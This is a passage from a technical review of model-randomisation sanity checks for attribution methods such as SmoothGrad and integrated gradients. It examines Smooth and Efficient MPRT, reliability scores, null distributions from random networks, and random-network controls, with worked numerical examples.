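Here eₖ and êₖ are the two networks' maps of the k-th copy, and ρ is the similarity measure. Hedström and colleagues randomised the layers from the bottom up and tried 1, 20, 50 and 300 copies. They recommend 50 because the scores changed little beyond that. They took the noise level from SmoothGrad and apparently set it at 20% of the range of pixel values. Their supplement gives the standard deviation as 0.2 divided by the range, but the rule it cites implies 0.2 times the range.

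On 1,000 ImageNet images, averaging greatly increased the SSIM of the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad but barely changed that of guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

This supports Binder and colleagues' argument that noise had made gradient maps look more sensitive to the weights. But the gap shrank by only about a tenth, so most of the difference between the methods has some other cause, unless a lot of noise remained after averaging.

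Smooth MPRT also blurs the difference between the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad. The test's averaging turns the vanilla gradient into SmoothGrad at 20% noise. SmoothGrad itself gets averaged twice, once by the method and once by the test. The variances of independent Gaussian noise add up, so SmoothGrad at 10% noise, the level Hedström and colleagues used, becomes SmoothGrad at:

√(0.10² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.22

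The test therefore compares SmoothGrad at 20% noise with SmoothGrad at 22%. This calculation applies to signed scores and is only approximate if one takes absolute values before averaging.

The two-pixel example shows the effect on all three methods. At the picture (2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 for both SmoothGrad and the test, the maps are:

| Method | Original test | Smooth MPRT |
|---|---|---|
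| Vanilla gradient | (0, w2) | (0.16·w1, 0.84·w2) |
| SmoothGrad | (0.16·w1, 0.84·w2) | (0.24·w1, 0.76·w2) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (w1, 0) | (0.92·w1, −0.08·w2) |

The black pixel's integrated gradients score is no longer zero, because the pixel differs from the baseline in each noisy copy. The positive and negative differences would cancel out if h were a straight line, but they do not quite cancel because h is flat above 1. The score is still small, so the bright pixel ranks first in absolute value unless w2 is about eleven times as large as w1. Smooth MPRT therefore does little to reduce the effect of the input multiplier, which is almost the same in every copy.

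Averaging also means the test requires a lot of computation. Hedström and colleagues used 20 noisy copies for SmoothGrad and 20 steps for integrated gradients, so with 50 test copies each map takes 1,000 backward passes. They acknowledge that noisiness is arguably a property of the attribution method. A developer who uses the vanilla gradient sees the speckled map, and a score for a smoothed version may not reflect how useful that map is.

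### Efficient MPRT

Efficient MPRT does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how complex each map is and checks whether full randomisation makes the map more complex. To measure complexity, the tester sorts the scores into B bins of equal width, as in a histogram, and calculates the entropy:

H(e) = −Σ_b p_b log p_b

Here p_b is the share of pixels in bin b. Entropy is zero if all the pixels fall in one bin and highest if they are spread evenly over all the bins. The test score is the relative rise in entropy:

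q = (H(ê) − H(e)) / H(e)

Suppose a map has eight pixels and the tester uses four bins:

| Map | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Random network | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |

The score is 0.25/1.75, or about 0.14. Hedström and colleagues used 100 bins, a number they chose by trial because standard rules gave inconsistent results.

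Efficient MPRT needs only two maps per picture, and the order of the layers doesn't matter. It also removes most of the advantage of pure noise, which scores about zero on this test because random maps are equally complex before and after randomisation. Other researchers have since adopted the test. For example, *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses it to evaluate explanations of classifiers for remote-sensing images.

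However, a histogram does not record where the scores are, so a map can change completely without affecting its entropy. Shuffling the pixels leaves the entropy unchanged, as does reversing every sign if the bins run from the lowest score to the highest. In the two-pixel example, each map has two different scores in two different bins, so the entropy is one bit for every method and almost any weights. All three methods therefore score zero even though their maps all change.

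A single extreme score can also dominate the result. If the scores of 10,000 pixels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the entropy with 100 bins is about 4.6, using natural logarithms. If one of those pixels rises to 100, all the others fall into the first bin and the entropy drops to about 0.001. Gradient maps often contain a few extreme scores, as Smilkov and colleagues noticed when they introduced SmoothGrad.

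For integrated gradients, blank pixels limit how far the entropy can rise. On MNIST, about 80% of the pixels score zero for any network, so they always share a bin. Even if the remaining pixels were spread evenly over the other 99 bins, the entropy would be only about 1.4 out of a possible 4.6. So the image still affects the result, even though the test avoids similarity measures.

### The new rankings

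Hedström and colleagues ran Efficient MPRT on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet, and on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They tested ten attribution methods, with random maps as a control. The rankings differed considerably from those of the original test. Guided backpropagation ranked above the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was best in all four settings, and none reached the highest possible entropy after randomisation.

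Random maps should come last, since they contain no information about the network. They ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and a form of LRP scored slightly lower still. Random maps score about zero, so SmoothGrad's maps in those settings must have become hardly more complex after randomisation, or even slightly simpler.

This counts against SmoothGrad only if a random network's map should be more complex than a trained network's. A trained network usually gives most of the probability to a few classes, while a random one spreads it more evenly, so randomisation raises the entropy of the output. Hedström and colleagues therefore expect an accurate map to become less informative too, and so to have higher entropy.

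But the entropy of the output and of the map can change independently. Dividing all the weights and biases of a trained network's output layer by 1,000 makes the logits nearly equal, so the probabilities are spread almost evenly over the classes and the output's entropy approaches its maximum. The scores in the maps from the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all shrink by the same factor, so the shape of their histograms does not change. Efficient MPRT would give all three methods a score of zero, although their maps describe the new network exactly as well as the old one.

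A random network's simple map can also be correct. In the one-filter network that Adebayo and colleagues analysed, a correct gradient map is uniform except near edges, whatever the weights are. A trained network might rely on many scattered details, so its correct map could be more complex than the random network's. The rise in entropy is therefore weak evidence about accuracy, and guided backpropagation's new rank does not show that it is better for debugging than the vanilla gradient.

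Hedström and colleagues also report that the maps from every method they tested changed to some degree, so all the methods pass if the test only checks for sensitivity to the weights. An edge detector that ignores the network would fail this weak test, but a method would pass even if its maps changed so little that a developer might not notice.

### Reliability scores

To find out whether the revised tests are more reliable, Hedström and colleagues disturbed the pictures and the networks' weights, either slightly or severely. A reliable test should give similar scores and the same ranking of methods after a slight disturbance, and different ones after a severe disturbance. They combined these criteria into a score from 0 to 1 and calculated it for four groups of attribution methods in each setting. Averaged over the four groups, the scores are:

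| Pictures and network | Original test | Smooth MPRT | Efficient MPRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Each revised test beat the original in 12 of the 16 comparisons, but most of the differences were small. Only Efficient MPRT on MNIST had a clear advantage, and on ResNet-18 it did no better than the original. The score measures consistency, so a test could score well while consistently measuring the wrong thing. None of the four groups included SmoothGrad, and only one included integrated gradients.

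### Null distributions

A comparison with one random network cannot show how much the result depends on that particular set of random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends using many random networks. The researcher chooses a statistic T that measures how well an explanation fits its network, and calculates it for the trained network and for each of B random ones. The values from the random networks form the null distribution, the range of results to expect if training had made no difference. The p-value is:

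p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

For example, if 3 of 100 random networks match or exceed the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. The 1 added to both the numerator and the denominator counts the trained network as part of the group. With B random networks, if the trained network were just another random one, it would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1), ignoring ties.

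With N random networks, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/(N + 1). This minimum is 0.0099 with 100 networks, 0.048 with 20 and 0.17 with 5. The test needs at least 19 random networks to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

For attribution methods, *The Dead Salmons* suggests using the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of changing the inputs. This statistic measures how accurate a map is for its own network, so a method that is accurate for every network would fail to reach significance. For example, when integrated gradients with a black baseline is applied to a linear model, each pixel's score equals the amount by which the output falls when that pixel turns black. The correlation is therefore 1 for the trained model and for every random one, so the p-value is also 1. A test of whether a map depends on training needs a statistic that training should change, such as the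 share of the score that falls on the relevant one of two objects.

The paper's experiments concern language models, but they illustrate how much the choice of reference matters. At every layer of BERT, simple classifiers using the model's activations predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing. However, no layer's result was significant when compared with results from 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. The paper also points out that researchers can instead randomise a single block, shuffle the labels or use partly trained networks, and that this choice affects what a significant result means.

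Retraining many networks on shuffled labels often takes too much computation. *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits* (2024) faced this problem when using attribution methods, including integrated gradients, to find genetic sites linked to disease. It trained ten networks on shuffled disease labels. By the formula above, ten networks cannot give a p-value below 0.09 for any one site. The study therefore pooled the scores from all ten, fitted half of a bell curve to them, and calculated p-values from the curve. This allows much smaller p-values, but they depend on the curve being accurate for very high scores, where the study found that it fitted approximately.

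### Comparing random networks with one another

Random networks can also show how similar two maps are when neither network has learned anything. Lucatelli and colleagues included this control in *GNN-VIEW*, where they made four comparisons with their trained weather model and five random versions of it:

| Maps compared | What the similarity reflects |
|---|---|
| Trained network and random network | Whatever does not depend on the learned weights |
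| Two random networks | The input, the baseline and the architecture |
| Trained network and the input itself | How far the map copies the input |
| Random network and the input itself | How far it does so without training |

The second comparison provides a reference for the first. Suppose the maps from a trained network and a random network have a correlation of 0.4. If the maps from two random networks also have a correlation of 0.4, the trained network's map is no more distinctive than a random one. If their correlation is 0.8, training has changed the map considerably.

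The random networks' integrated gradients maps resembled one another more than they resembled the trained network's maps. The same was true of the rankings of input fields, such as temperature at a given altitude. Although the maps did not copy the input's spatial patterns, each variable's total score partly followed the size of its input values, so the input multiplier may still have influenced which variables ranked highest. Gradient × input gave similar results.

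Five random networks are too few to give a significant p-value for a single map, so Lucatelli and colleagues compared the correlations across 50 forecasts at a time. All the forecasts came from one trained network, so the result is more certain for that network but may not hold for others.

Noise can distort this comparison too. Suppose all the maps share a pattern with variance 1 and differ only in unrelated noise. If the noise in the random networks' maps also has variance 1, the correlation between two of them is 0.5. If the noise in the trained network's map has variance 3, that map's correlation with a random network's map is only 1/√(4 × 2), or about 0.35. The trained network's map would look distinctive only because it was noisier. Comparing the maps of two separately trained networks would help detect this, since noisy maps would also differ from each other.

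Lucatelli and colleagues did not make that comparison, but their deletion tests suggest that noise is not the main explanation. They replaced input values with their averages, starting with those with the highest integrated gradients scores, and measured how much the forecast changed. They never replaced the latest value of the variable being forecast at the target location, because a skip connection copies it straight to the output and any method that ranked it first would look accurate. Replacing the highest-scoring values first changed the forecast more than replacing values in random order. When they replaced one field at a time, the integrated gradients scores also predicted the effect on the forecast better than the size of the input values did.

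Noise alone could not have identified the influential inputs. However, the deletion tests probably favoured integrated gradients, because they replaced values with nearly the same averages that the method used as its baseline. The same bias arises in the linear case that Picard and colleagues analysed.
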